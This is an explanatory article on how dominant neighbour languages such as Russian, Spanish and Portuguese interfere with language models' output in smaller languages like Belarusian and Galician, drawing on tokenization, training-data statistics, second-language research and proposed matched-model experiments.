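# Interference from dominant neighbour languages in AI models used in smaller languages

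## Smaller languages, dominant neighbours and multilingual models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer in dozens or even hundreds of languages, but they learn those languages from very unequal amounts of text. When someone writes to a model in a smaller language, here meaning one with little text available for training, a larger neighbouring language may influence the answer. The answer may borrow the neighbour's words, give a word the meaning it has across the border, or repeat the neighbour's facts and norms. Such effects are usually called interference, which roughly means that the neighbour's language causes a departure from the smaller language's own usage, facts or norms.

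Nearly all speakers of Galician, a Romance language of north-western Spain, also know Spanish, and Portugal lies just to the south. Arias-Arias, Domínguez Vázquez and Valcárcel Riveiro (2024), in *Der Effizienz- und Intelligenzbegriff in der Lexikographie und künstlichen Intelligenz*, asked the free version of ChatGPT (then 3.5) to write dictionary entries for five very common Galician verbs, among them *facer* (to do) and *dicir* (to say). They wrote the request in Galician and added *en galego* ("in Galician") at the end, because without it the answer often came back in Portuguese or Spanish. Even with this addition, much of the text was in Portuguese and some was in Spanish. In one session, the introductions used the Galician forms *unha* (a) and *lingua* (language), while in the other, a closing paragraph on a verb's importance to Galician used the Portuguese *uma* and *língua*.

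The three linguists suspect that the system falls back on similar languages when it has too little material in the requested one. That seems plausible, but they could not inspect the training data, and their experiment was a pilot, with two sessions and five verbs on a model that is now old. They also do not report how much of the text was in each language.

The study's comparison with German is more useful. The same request in German also produced poor dictionary entries, whose word overlap with the standard German dictionary was 5.6%, compared with 6.5% between the Galician entries and the Galician academy's dictionary. The entries were probably bad in both languages because the model's training included too little dictionary text, but only the Galician ones slipped into a neighbouring language. The Galician entries were also written as short essays with an introduction and a conclusion,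 apparently because the model interpreted *artigo* as "essay". That mistake has no obvious connection to Portuguese. A single bad answer can result from both a neighbouring language's influence and a lack of knowledge, and the two problems need different remedies.

### How one model learns many languages

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from the smallest units and keeps joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list of tokens reaches a fixed size. This list is the model's vocabulary, which all its languages share. Frequent strings in large languages get their own entries, while words of a smaller language are more often split into several tokens.

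*FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a public collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, also compares how many tokens different tokenizers use per word. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma models, with about 256,000 entries, uses an average of 1.31 tokens for an English word, 2.05 for a Russian one and 3.51 for one in Telugu, a language of southern India. The gap widens with a smaller vocabulary. A tokenizer from the French company Mistral, with about 33,000 entries, uses 1.45 tokens for an English word and 9.83 for a Telugu one. Galician is not in the comparison, but it probably takes far fewer tokens per word than Telugu because tokenizers can build its words from pieces already included for Spanish and Portuguese.

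A multilingual model stores one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, whichever language the token appears in. The word *verbo* is spelled the same in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, so if it is a single token, all three languages use the same embedding and all three shape it. Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) made deliberate use of this in *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*. They built two Galician models by further training existing models for Catalan, Spanish and English. First they made a new vocabulary of 50,257 tokens from Galician text. If a token was also in the old vocabulary, they kept its embedding; every other token started from the average of the old embeddings. A token shared by Spanish and Galician therefore started with an embedding shaped by its use in Spanish. This usually helps, which is why a team with only 2.1 billion words of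 Galician would want to do it, but it works less well for a word that means something else in Galician.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, the quantity to reduce is the average of −log *p*(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole corpus. Because it is an average, it splits by language:

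total loss = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …

where *L* is the average loss in one language and *w* is that language's share of the tokens. A language that makes up a thousandth of the corpus has a thousandth of the weight. Training rewards a small gain in Spanish more than a large one in Galician, unless the developers change the mix. Nor does the procedure need any switch that sets the language. The model has to work out from the preceding text which language should come next, and an instruction such as *en galego* is simply more preceding text.

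A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample requests with good answers and on judgements of which of two answers is better. This post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and to add warnings when answering others. Chen and Jumelet (2026) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* that training material of this kind is scarce outside the large languages, so post-training happens mostly in those.

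They also measured how post-training affects grammar. Their test has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair differ in one inflection, such as a verb that does or does not agree with its subject, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy for the largest models of six families fell from 81.9% before post-training to 78.3% after it. The drop varied considerably between developers, with Gemma 4 losing 9.5 points and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 only one.

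Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training does the most harm to languages with little text. In raw points, the group with the least text lost slightly less than the group with the most, 2.8 against 3.3. Their conclusion looks more convincing when the loss is measured as a share of each group's original margin above chance, about 18% for the first group and 7% for the second. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the post-trained models received the sentences in a chat format and the others received them without one. A loss of accuracy also does not show that a model is using more forms from a neighbouring language, since it can get worse at Galician without using more Portuguese forms.

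Naming the language helped modestly in these tests, which is relevant to the dictionary example. Adding one sentence of context in the language under test, along the lines of "This is a sentence in German", raised the average for models without post-training from 81.9% to 84.0%.

### How unequal the text is

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of web text for training, with about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Galician has 3.1 billion tokens. Spanish has 658 billion, about 210 times as many, and English has 16 trillion, more than 5,000 times as many. Even the small figures can be too high, because some of the text counted for a language may be in its neighbour's language. Most of the "Bosnian" text in the collection turned out to be Serbian.

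Developers can change the proportions of languages in the web text they train on. *MrBERT* (2026) gives the exact number of training tokens per language for a family of multilingual models that fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Galician had 5.2 billion, Portuguese 72 billion, Spanish 524 billion and English 4.1 trillion. There was still about 100 times as much Spanish as Galician, half the ratio in the web collection, and Galician made up less than a thousandth of the total. Belarusian, Icelandic and Faroese are not on the list.

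Quantity cannot be the whole story, though. Both the web and the *MrBERT* mix contain far more Spanish than Portuguese, and yet ChatGPT's Galician slid mostly into Portuguese. If its training text looked anything like the web, the closer relative beat the bigger one. (Some linguists go further and regard Galician as a variety of Portuguese.)

### Related, dominant, in contact

The term "neighbour language" covers three different properties. Two languages may be related, descending from a common ancestor and so sharing words and grammar. One may be dominant, with far more text and more social power than the other. They may also be in contact, with many people who use both or who live under the same institutions. The word counts below come from *FineWeb2*.

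| Smaller language | Neighbour | Related | In contact | Billions of words, smaller / neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Russian | closely | yes | 1.17 / 588.6 |
| Galician | Spanish | closely | yes | 1.24 / 261.5 |
| Galician | Portuguese | very closely | across a border | 1.24 / 109.5 |
| Estonian | Russian | no | yes | 6.56 / 588.6 |
| Faroese | Danish | less closely | yes | outside the 80 largest / 28.1 |
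| Faroese | Icelandic | closely | limited | outside the 80 largest / 1.70 |

Belarusian and Russian are both East Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, and both have official status in Belarus. Russian prevails in much of public life there and has about 500 times as much text. If a model writes Belarusian that resembles Russian, the cause could be the similarity between the languages, the social dominance of Russian or the larger amount of Russian text. Researchers cannot separate these causes by studying this pair alone.

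Estonian is unrelated to Russian. It belongs to the Uralic family, like Finnish, and uses the Latin alphabet, so a model with a shared vocabulary has few strings common to both languages to confuse. Speakers of the two languages have still had close contact, as Estonia was under Soviet rule until 1991 and has a large Russian-speaking minority. Estonian is now the country's only official language, so Russian is dominant mainly in the amount of text, with about 90 times as much. Any Russian influence on a model's Estonian would probably come less through look-alike words than through content, such as the Russian account of an event in both countries' history.

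Among larger languages, Icelandic is the closest relative of Faroese, but Danish is the dominant neighbour. The Faroe Islands belong to the Kingdom of Denmark, children learn Danish at school, and Danish has more than sixteen times as much text in the collection as Icelandic. Faroese is not among the collection's 80 largest languages, so it has less than a sixtieth as much text as Danish by file size. Nobody can predict whether a model trained on too little Faroese will use an Icelandic ending or a Danish word by mistake. It may well do both in one sentence, and a test that looks only for Danish would then miss the Icelandic error.

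### English as a second source of influence

English influences nearly all of these languages, whatever their neighbours. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. English makes up 55% of the collection that Oepen and colleagues describe and about two thirds of the training tokens of *MrBERT*. Gamallo and colleagues cite an English share of 92.65% for GPT-3, an ancestor of the model in the dictionary experiment.

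Some of the influence comes through training text in the smaller language itself. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a training corpus of about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from one sample of 155 million English documents. It is the largest open corpus for many European languages with little or moderate amounts of text. Training on it exposes a model to far more of the language than would otherwise be possible. But the topics, the examples and much of the phrasing come from English web pages, and local matters appear only to the extent that somebody wrote about them in English. Post-training in large languages, especially English, adds to this influence.

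An odd phrase in a model's Estonian may well be a literal translation from English, and the fact that Russian is a neighbouring language is not enough to show that the phrase came from Russian. The source is even harder to identify in Faroese, because English and Danish are both Germanic languages and an un-Faroese construction may have a parallel in each.

### Four levels of influence

A neighbour's language can leave traces at four levels.

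The first level is form, which covers spelling, word choice, grammar, or the language of a whole passage, as in the Galician entries. The second is meaning, where a word belongs to the smaller language but carries the neighbour's sense. Belarusian *dyvan* is a carpet and Russian *divan* is a sofa, so a model might use *dyvan* to mean a sofa in an otherwise correct Belarusian sentence. The third is facts. A model asked in Faroese about schools might describe the Danish system, and one asked in Belarusian about a poet might give the version of the poet's life that is usual in Russian sources. The last is norms, which covers values, manners and safety behaviour (what a model refuses, what it warns about, and whose emergency number or law it points to).

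Evidence of influence at one level does not establish influence at another. The Galician entries were largely Portuguese in form, yet they were about Galician, and one session added remarks on how much the language varies from place to place. A model can just as easily explain Danish law in faultless Faroese. The levels also require different tests. Sentence pairs can test whether a model gets verb agreement right, but they cannot detect a one-sided account of a war. Checking whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in Russian also refuses it in Belarusian requires making the request in both languages.

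## What counts as interference

The term "interference" comes from research on people who speak two languages. The American linguist Uriel Weinreich gave it its usual meaning in *Languages in Contact* (1953), where he used it for any "deviation from the norms of either language" that bilinguals produce because they know more than one. Muysken (1984), in *Linguistic Dimensions of Language Contact*, contrasts this with Einar Haugen's slightly older definition of borrowing as the attempt to reproduce in one language a pattern found in another. Weinreich's definition is wider because it also covers influence without copying, as when a Belarusian avoids a correct Belarusian word because it looks Russian.

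Weinreich also separated interference in speech, which he compared to sand carried by a stream, from interference in a language, which he compared to sand settled on the bottom of a lake. hellog's *発話における干渉と言語における干渉* (2014), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes the passage, which includes a way to tell the two apart. In Belarusian, for example, a Russian word has become part of the language if people use it because they have heard others use it when speaking Belarusian. If they use it only because they know Russian, it is interference in speech. Weinreich thought that social conditions affected the amount of interference. His table of them, which appears in another hellog post (2014), lists the social value of the other language, conversation with fellow bilinguals and emotional speech as factors that promote it. The need to be understood is among the factors that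 hold it back.

Interference is harder to prove than to define, as Muysken found with Andean Spanish. Rural speakers there may say *papas comió* ("potatoes ate", for "he ate potatoes"). Quechua, the main indigenous language of the region, puts the object before the verb, so many scholars attributed this and other features to Quechua. Muysken raises three objections. Many people who talk this way know no Quechua, so any interference must have happened in an earlier generation. Many of the features could equally be simplifications that language learners make anyway. Spanish also has its own rule for moving an object to the front, which gives the same word order when the speaker leaves out the subject. *Juan papas comió*, which includes the subject, would point more clearly to Quechua, but such sentences are rare or absent in Ecuadorian Spanish. Still, bilinguals and beginners use the *papas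 comió* pattern more often than people who speak only Spanish. This difference is the best evidence for interference in the example, since resemblance to Quechua would not be enough on its own.

### Positive and negative transfer

Knowing another language also helps. Psychologists who studied how one skill affects another used the word "transfer" for both help and interference. *The rise and fall of linguistic transfer* (Ozernyi, 2022) traces the first clear definition to John McGeoch in 1942. Transfer is positive if training in one activity makes a second easier to learn, negative if it makes the second harder, and zero if it makes no difference.

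Robert Lado brought the idea into language teaching. In 1957 he wrote that people tend to transfer the forms and meanings of their native language and culture to the foreign ones, as Selinker recalls in *Some Unresolved Issues in an ELT New Media Age* (2011). His mention of culture is useful for studying language models because a neighbour language may influence them at four levels, and two of these, facts and norms, are not strictly matters of language.

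The same habit can produce both helpful and harmful transfer. Portuguese speakers who assume that Galician works like Portuguese will be right about most of the vocabulary and grammar. Their correct sentences don't show that they relied on Portuguese, so the habit is noticeable only when it causes errors. A list of errors therefore makes a related language look more harmful than it is.

The benefit of already knowing a similar language can be large. *L1 and L2 Distance Effects in Learning L3 Dutch* uses speaking test scores from people with many different first and second languages who were learning Dutch as a third. They scored lower the further their first language was from Dutch in vocabulary and word structure. This distance accounted for 47.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 32.4% for the second language. These are correlations, and speakers of languages close to Dutch may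 have had other advantages, such as more contact with Dutch before the test.

Ozernyi complains that "transfer" has become an umbrella term for any trace of an earlier language in a later one. In the eighteenth century it meant something like copying a property from one thing to another. By McGeoch's time it had come to mean "influence", which Ozernyi considers hopelessly vague. The complaint applies to "interference" too, and a definition that researchers can use on models has to include a way to check what caused a trace.

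Errors can also resemble neither language. In 1972 Larry Selinker argued that people trying to express themselves in a second language build a structured system of their own, which he called an interlanguage. His main evidence was that learners produce new forms. In one of his examples, a Spanish speaker at a London kiosk asks "How much cost banana?", is not understood, and tries again with "How much does cost banana?" English speakers use *does* in questions and for emphasis, but not like this, and Spanish has no such word. Selinker also observed that most learners stop improving at some point, often far from native usage, even after years of exposure. He called this fossilization.

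Interference became a less popular research topic soon afterwards. Eric Kellerman noted in *Transfer and Non-Transfer* (1979) that researchers were mostly ignoring interference errors, once a favourite topic of applied linguists, and studying how learners' language develops instead.

### Why a close language intrudes more

Kellerman kept working on transfer, but he asked why learners transfer some things and hold back others. Part of his answer was psychotypology, the distance a learner perceives between two languages. *Psychotypology of Chinese learners of English and its influence on the acquisition* (Xia, 2017) reviews the evidence. In a 1981 study, Jordens and Kellerman showed Dutch speakers idioms based on Dutch ones. Learners with fairly limited German tended to accept these idioms in German, while learners at a similar stage in English rejected them in English. Dutch people generally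 think of German as close to Dutch, and the learners apparently expected it to share even unusual expressions.

Kellerman also found that learners are reluctant to transfer an expression that seems to them peculiar to their own language, and that they transfer less as they get to know the new language. Perceived distance is a personal belief and may be wrong. Xia thinks a teacher who stresses the similarities between two languages could make learners transfer more.

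Research on third languages suggests that a language's closeness to the one being learned can matter more than how well the learner knows it. Håkan Ringbom tested people in Finland who knew both Finnish and Swedish and were learning English. According to Xia's review, most of their errors reflected Swedish grammar, however well they knew Swedish, and Finnish left no evident trace. Swedish is related to English and Finnish is not, so the closer language interfered even for people who knew Finnish better. The result cannot separate real closeness from perceived closeness, because Swedish is closer to English in both respects. In Galician, ChatGPT likewise slipped mostly into Portuguese, although there is more text in Spanish.

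Another explanation is that learners rely on whatever foreign language they learned before. Bardel and Falk (2007), in *The role of the second language in third language acquisition*, studied where learners of a third language put the word for "not". They argued that learning a third language differs in kind from learning a second, and that the second language can override the mother tongue even in grammar. *Testing the Developmentally Moderated Transfer Hypothesis* reports a large replication that contradicts them, in which neither the first nor the second language determined the position of the negation. The original study also turned out to have used very little data. The evidence for closeness between languages looks stronger than the evidence for second-language status.

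In *Mental control of the bilingual lexico-semantic system* (1998), David Green gave an influential account of how bilinguals keep out the unwanted language. In his model, when a speaker wants to name something, the words for it become active in both languages. Each word carries a tag for its language, and a control system suppresses words with the wrong tag, most strongly those that are most active. A speaker's dominant language therefore needs more suppression than the weaker one. The model makes the surprising prediction that switching back into the dominant language should take longer than switching into the weaker one, since there is more suppression to undo. Experiments have often found this, though not always.

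### A definition for language models

A model shows interference when the dominant neighbour language causes it to depart from the smaller language's own usage, facts or norms. Like Weinreich's definition, this one requires both a deviation and a cause. It is narrower, though, because it covers only the dominant language's influence on the smaller one, whereas Weinreich would also have counted Belarusian traces in Russian.

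Interference is a departure from normal usage in the smaller language that the dominant neighbour language caused. A random typing error in Belarusian does not count, because Russian did not cause it. A word that came from Russian long ago does not count either if everybody now uses it, because it is part of normal Belarusian usage.

Lack of knowledge and interference can both contribute to the same error. If a model with almost no information about Faroese schools describes the Danish system instead, the lack of knowledge explains why the answer is wrong, and Danish influence explains why the model chose the Danish system. Adding Faroese text to the training data might correct the answer, while removing Danish text might only lead the model to invent one.

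Machine-learning researchers use a confusingly similar term, negative interference, for a drop in a model's score in one language caused by training on another. A model that has to fit more languages into the same number of parameters may get worse at Belarusian verb endings, and the wrong endings need not look Russian. If the same amount of Turkish training data would have done the same damage, the cause is crowding, not Russian in particular. A model's Belarusian can also improve overall while its remaining errors become more Russian.

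Code-switching, in which a speaker alternates between two languages, is a skill. Poplack (1983), in *Bilingual Competence*, reviewed research on Spanish in the United States, and her subtitle frames the choice as "linguistic interference" or "grammatical integrity". A few years earlier, she had found that Puerto Ricans in New York switched almost entirely at points where the grammar of both languages allowed it. A model that follows a user's switches between Galician and Spanish is therefore not showing interference. If the user writes only Galician and the answer contains a Spanish clause, that is language confusion, meaning output in a language the user did not ask for. Language confusion counts as interference if the dominant neighbour language causes it. A Galician answer that drifts into English is also language confusion, but it is not interference because Spanish did not cause it.

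Translation-like prose is harder to separate from interference. Translated text often keeps the word order or idioms of the original. In Belarusian, these traces are Russian influence if the original was Russian, but not if it was English. *ReMova* (Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for translating English into Belarusian, describes a case involving Russian. Belazar, an early program for translating Russian into Belarusian, produced artificial forms that spread to the media, and through repetition people gradually came to regard them as correct. Google Translate and Yandex Translate later added to the problem. Pilinka and colleagues treat unreviewed machine translation as a separate category from interference. This is sensible for cleaning data, where the two need different filters, but in a model's output a Belazar form and a direct Russian influence may be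 indistinguishable.

### Hard cases

The Belarusian word for a Bolshevik, *balšavik*, comes from Russian, but by Weinreich's criterion it is now Belarusian, so its use in a model's output is not an error. *Kanešnie* ("of course", from Russian *konechno*) is less clear. Many people say it when speaking Belarusian, while careful writers prefer *viadoma*. Whether it counts as interference depends on the kind of text, since it is common usage in a chat between friends but a departure from the norm in a school textbook. The Belazar forms are even harder to classify, because they were errors when they appeared but readers have since got used to them. Pilinka and colleagues report that Belarusian linguists disagree about this. Some doubt whether texts full of machine-translated language can represent Belarusian in research, while another regards online media as a record of the living language as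 it changes. A study of interference has to choose its reference texts and state their date, or its verdict on a sentence will differ from that of a study using other texts.

Surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian, is a common way of speaking in Ukraine. A user who asks for a dialogue in surzhyk is asking for some Russian words, so a model that answers in polished Ukrainian or plain Russian has failed. An arbitrary mixture would also fail, since surzhyk speakers have habits about which words and endings they take from each language, even if these vary from place to place. Weinreich allowed that contact may produce something new. Matthews, rereading him, picks out his remark that forms of speech may "crystallize" as a new language, and his example from Germany of something close to an intermediate language between dialect and standard. A user may want surzhyk even if it is not that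 settled. Interference should be judged against the variety the user asked for or, if the user did not name one, the variety the user wrote in. However, a user who writes in surzhyk without comment may well want an answer in standard Ukrainian, and either choice seems defensible.

Some languages have more than one standard. Belarusian has the official one and an alternative known as Taraškievica, and the two differ in vocabulary and grammar as well as in spelling. "Plan" is *plan* in the official standard, just as in Russian, and *plian* in Taraškievica. Taraškievica users may regard the first as Russified, yet in a text that follows the official standard it is correct. Galician has a similar division. A minority of writers use a spelling close to Portuguese, in which *língua* is right and the academy's *lingua* is not, so even the Portuguese-looking forms in ChatGPT's dictionary entries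 were not all errors by everyone's standard. (They clashed with *lingua* in the other session, though, which suggests that the system was not following any standard.)

Automatic tools tend to blur this distinction. Pilinka and colleagues wanted text in the official standard, so they ran a spellchecker over their Belarusian and dropped sentences in which it found too many problems. This removed 692 of the 7,899 sentence pairs in one collection. They describe the measure as a stand-in for Taraškievica influence and chronic misspelling. That is reasonable for building their system, but the measure would be useless as a count of interference because it lumps together a rival standard, bad typing and Russian influence.

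Mixing the two standards in a single text is a different kind of mistake, and Russian may or may not be the cause. The official standard often looks more like Russian, but it also has far more text. Pilinka and colleagues cite a dataset of Belarusian posts and comments in which fewer than 10% of the examples used Taraškievica. A slip from *plian* to *plan* could therefore come from Russian or from the larger amount of text in the official standard.

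The two languages may also share a word. Galician and Spanish share *verbo*, so its appearance in a Galician sentence is not evidence of interference. (If a shared word has a different meaning in each language, it is a false friend, and using it in the neighbour's sense is a departure.) Interference can also affect the choice between synonyms. Galician has *fiestra*, *ventá* and *xanela* for "window". *Ventá* resembles Spanish *ventana* and *xanela* resembles Portuguese *janela*, but all three are good Galician. A model could always write *ventá* without making an error, but if Galician authors mostly use *fiestra*, the model's usage would depart from theirs, and Spanish might be the reason. Interference of this sort consists only of differences in frequency, so a teacher who marks one text at a time would not find it, and neither would a benchmark made of right and wrong sentences.

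Avoiding words because they look Russian also counts as interference. Many people who use Belarusian today grew up in Russian-speaking families and started using Belarusian as teenagers or young adults. They differ in how far they favour forms that look unlike Russian. If a model writing in the official standard avoided *plan* because its training had penalised Russian-looking words, Russian would have caused a departure from the standard that contains no Russian, and counting Russian-looking words would not detect it.

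### From speakers to models

None of the research on bilinguals concerned machines. Using it to predict how models behave takes an argument by analogy, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A bilingual speaker and a multilingual model both keep two languages in one store.
2. In both, forms from the two languages compete, and they compete more when the languages are close.
3. In both, something has to keep the unwanted language out, and it sometimes fails.
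4. So findings about interference in speakers should also hold for models.

The first premise is even more literally true of models than of people. Weinreich noticed that a Russian learning English may treat the soft Russian *t* and the English *t*, which comes with a puff of breath, as the same sound. Selinker says such speakers "make the same what cannot be the same". Learners do this by mishearing, whereas models do it by design, because each token shared between languages has a single embedding.

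The second premise is plausible, since Galician *unha* and Portuguese *uma* compete for probability as the next token. Long stretches of Galician could nearly pass for Portuguese, and such text does little to make one word more likely than the other. But Kellerman's learners acted on how close they thought German was, and they might have been wrong, whereas for a model closeness presumably depends on how much the texts of the two languages overlap, in tokens and in the patterns around them.

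The third premise is the weakest. Green described a control system that is separate from the words and suppresses them. Language models are not designed with such a component. Training may produce something that behaves like one, but only experiments on models can show whether it does.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion goes too far, because several findings about people depend on things a model lacks, such as a mother tongue. Ordinary pretraining mixes all of a model's languages together, so the model has no first or second language, and the idea that a second language intrudes more than the first does not apply. Continued pretraining, as in the Galician models of Gamallo and colleagues, is a partial exception, because the order of learning could matter there.

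A model has no social identity either. Some factors in Weinreich's table, such as the prestige of the other language, depend on what speakers feel and whom they are talking to. A Belarusian, for example, may choose the less Russian of two words to make a point. A model has no such motive, but it can learn these preferences from text written by people who do.

People simplify when a language is difficult for them, and they need time to undo the suppression of a language. A standard model has no effort to save, because it spends about the same amount of computation on each token whether the word is easy or hard. Green's prediction about slower switching therefore has no obvious counterpart in models. Selinker's fossilization does not carry over well either. Learners stop improving while still surrounded by the language, but a model stops improving when its developers stop training it, and they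 can resume.

Given equal amounts of text, a close language should interfere more than a distant one. Interference should be worse where the smaller language has little text, since the model then has to rely on patterns learned elsewhere. Pilinka and colleagues suspect this happens with Belarusian, where they have seen traces of Ukrainian and Polish as well as Russian. The most helpful transfer language may also be the one that interferes most. *Positieve En Negatieve Interferentieverschijnselen bij het leren Van Meerdere Vreemde Talen* (2014), a teacher's account of her experience in the Netherlands and Argentina, observes that the more two foreign languages have in common, the harder a learner has to work to separate them. Some errors should belong to neither language. Text in the neighbour's language earlier in a conversation should also increase interference, much as Weinreich expected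 bilinguals to show more of it when talking with each other.

Models may do worse than people with idioms. Dutch learners avoided using expressions that seemed peculiarly Dutch to them. There is no particular reason to expect a model to do the same, so its output could contain more literal translations of idioms from the neighbour language than a learner's does. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

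### Testing the cause with matched models

The comparison that helped Muysken, between people who know Quechua and people who do not, is only approximate, because the two groups also differ in schooling, wealth and much else. Researchers can do better with models, because they can choose the text a model learns from. To find out how Russian affects a model's Belarusian, they would train two models with the same design, procedure and Belarusian text. One would also get, say, 20 billion words of Russian, and the other 20 billion words of a large language unrelated to Belarusian, such as Turkish.

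Replacing the Russian with Turkish is a better test than leaving it out. Without a replacement, the second model would be trained on 20 billion fewer words, and its Belarusian might suffer because it had learned less about language and the world. The Turkish text makes up for some of that loss. It also takes up about as much of the model's capacity as Russian does, so the effect of crowding largely cancels out. Any English in the training data is the same for both models, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

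Researchers still have to decide whether the two models should share a vocabulary. Developers normally build a vocabulary from the training text, and one built with much Russian will split Belarusian words differently from one built with much Turkish. A shared vocabulary isolates the effect of the text, but separate vocabularies are closer to normal practice. The texts also differ in subject matter, because Russian web pages contain more about Belarus than Turkish ones do. In a study of words and grammar, researchers could train on the same documents translated into both languages, in the manner of *MultiSynt/MT*. That would defeat the purpose of a study of facts, because the possible influence being studied is the account of Belarus in Russian sources.

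Pilinka and colleagues tested whether cleaning the training data improves translation. They trained three existing models further, once on cleaned pairs of English and Belarusian texts and once on uncleaned pairs, keeping the total amount, the share from each source and all the settings the same. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Cleaning raised the score of Google's TranslateGemma from 28.3 to 32.6 and that of Gemma 4 from 27.8 to 31.4, while the score of NLLB, a model made only for translation, rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Because the other conditions were the same, this is good evidence that the cleaning caused the gains. However, it is unclear how much of the gains came from removing Russian influence, because the same filters also removed misspellings, duplicates, poor translations and Taraškievica. The BLEU scores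 cannot be used to separate these effects, because BLEU treats a Russian word like any other wrong word.

A test of interference would have to change only the Russian and count errors that follow Russian patterns separately from other errors. Suppose the two models each write 10,000 words of Belarusian, and readers who know both languages mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each text. The numbers below are invented.

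| Errors in 10,000 words | Trained with Russian | Trained with Turkish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-shaped | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) | +3 points |
| All others | 200 (2%) | 800 (8%) | −6 points |
| Total | 600 (6%) | 900 (9%) | −3 points |

The model with Russian is clearly better, with a third fewer errors, but it also has more interference, by 3 percentage points. A study that reports only total errors would not show this increase. In machine-learning terms, there is no negative interference relative to Turkish, because performance in Belarusian went up.

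The model trained on Turkish still makes some errors that resemble Russian, because both models learned from Belarusian text that contains some Russian words and because a few errors will look Russian by coincidence. Subtracting these errors lowers the estimated effect of the added Russian from 4 points to 3. The test therefore measures only the influence of the Russian text that the researchers added, not all Russian influence on the model.

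The share of errors that are Russian-shaped is a poor substitute for the rate. The share is two thirds in the first model and one ninth in the second. A third model with 150 errors, 100 of them Russian-shaped, would also have a share of two thirds, although it would make no more Russian-shaped errors than the model trained on Turkish. As a model improves in other ways, the share can rise without any increase in interference.

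A test with 10,000 fixed gaps to fill can show what would have stood in place of each Russian word, which free writing cannot show because the two models write different sentences. Suppose the totals were the same as in the table, and 220 of the 300 additional Russian-shaped errors fell in gaps that the other model also got wrong, but in some other way. In those gaps the added Russian only changed the kind of mistake. In the other 80 it replaced a correct answer, so it must have corrected 380 gaps elsewhere to give the overall improvement of 300. All 300 additional errors are interference under the definition, including the 220 that did not replace a correct answer. Speakers may still object to those 220, since a Russian word in a Belarusian text can bother them more than a plain mistake.

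The count leaves out departures that contain no Russian form, such as avoiding good Belarusian words that look Russian. These are counted as other errors, or not at all if each sentence is correct. Finding them requires comparing how often the two models and Belarusian authors use each word.

Training more models would help separate causes that occur together in real life. A third model with 20 billion words of Ukrainian would show whether Russian interferes because it is related to Belarusian or because there is so much of it, and further models with 2 billion and 200 billion words of Russian would show how the effect grows with the amount. Social dominance is harder to isolate because it has already shaped the Belarusian that people write. These experiments are feasible with small models. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT without Russian, so for commercial systems they must rely on weaker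 evidence, such as a system using forms whose only likely source is Russian much more often than Belarusian writers do.

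## How the neighbour's language enters the training data

Before training a model, developers sort web pages by language. The pages sorted as Belarusian or Galician usually include some text in the neighbour's language. Some of this text is whole pages that the sorting software mislabelled. The rest appears within pages that are in the smaller language, either because the writer mixed languages or because a translation program produced the page. This text is much harder to find.

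### Pages under the wrong label

Language identification software is simple compared with a language model. Two common programs, GlotLID and OpenLID, split a text into words and short strings of letters, add up the numbers they have learned for each piece, and pick the language that best matches the sum (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*). *FineWeb2* used GlotLID, and Oepen and colleagues used OpenLID. Both programs give a text a single label, even if the text is correct in two languages.

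Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, built a test from such texts. They collected short sentences made up entirely of words common in both languages of a pair, and native speakers or advanced students confirmed that each sentence was correct in their language. For example, *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") is both Czech and Slovak. The table gives the percentage of sentences that received each label; the rest were labelled as other languages.

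| Sentences correct in both | GlotLID | OpenLID |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese / Galician | 97 / 2 | 68 / 31 |
| Spanish / Catalan | 81 / 12 | 72 / 1 |
| Czech / Slovak | 83 / 17 | 91 / 9 |
| Norwegian / Danish | 57 / 43 | 67 / 29 |

Both labels are correct for each of these sentences, but a Galician corpus sorted line by line with GlotLID would lose a lot of ordinary Galician. It would not gain any Portuguese this way, and the remaining text would, if anything, look less like Portuguese than real Galician does. The Portuguese-Galician sentences are also only about eight words long, and a whole page contains more clues to its language.

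Contamination occurs when a page in the neighbour's language gets the smaller language's label. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers check random documents from their collection and estimated how many were in a language other than the one on the label. The 95% confidence intervals were 0–3% for Galician, 6–12% for Croatian, 19–31% for Asturian and 66–75% for Bosnian. Documents labelled as Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, were often in Spanish, and those labelled as Bosnian were mostly in Serbian.

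Bosnian did so badly largely because of a missing label. Serbs write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the version of OpenLID in use had a label only for Serbian in Cyrillic, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem. Most of the text collected as Uyghur turned out to be Kazakh and Kyrgyz in the Arabic script, and the program used to identify languages covered those two only in Cyrillic.

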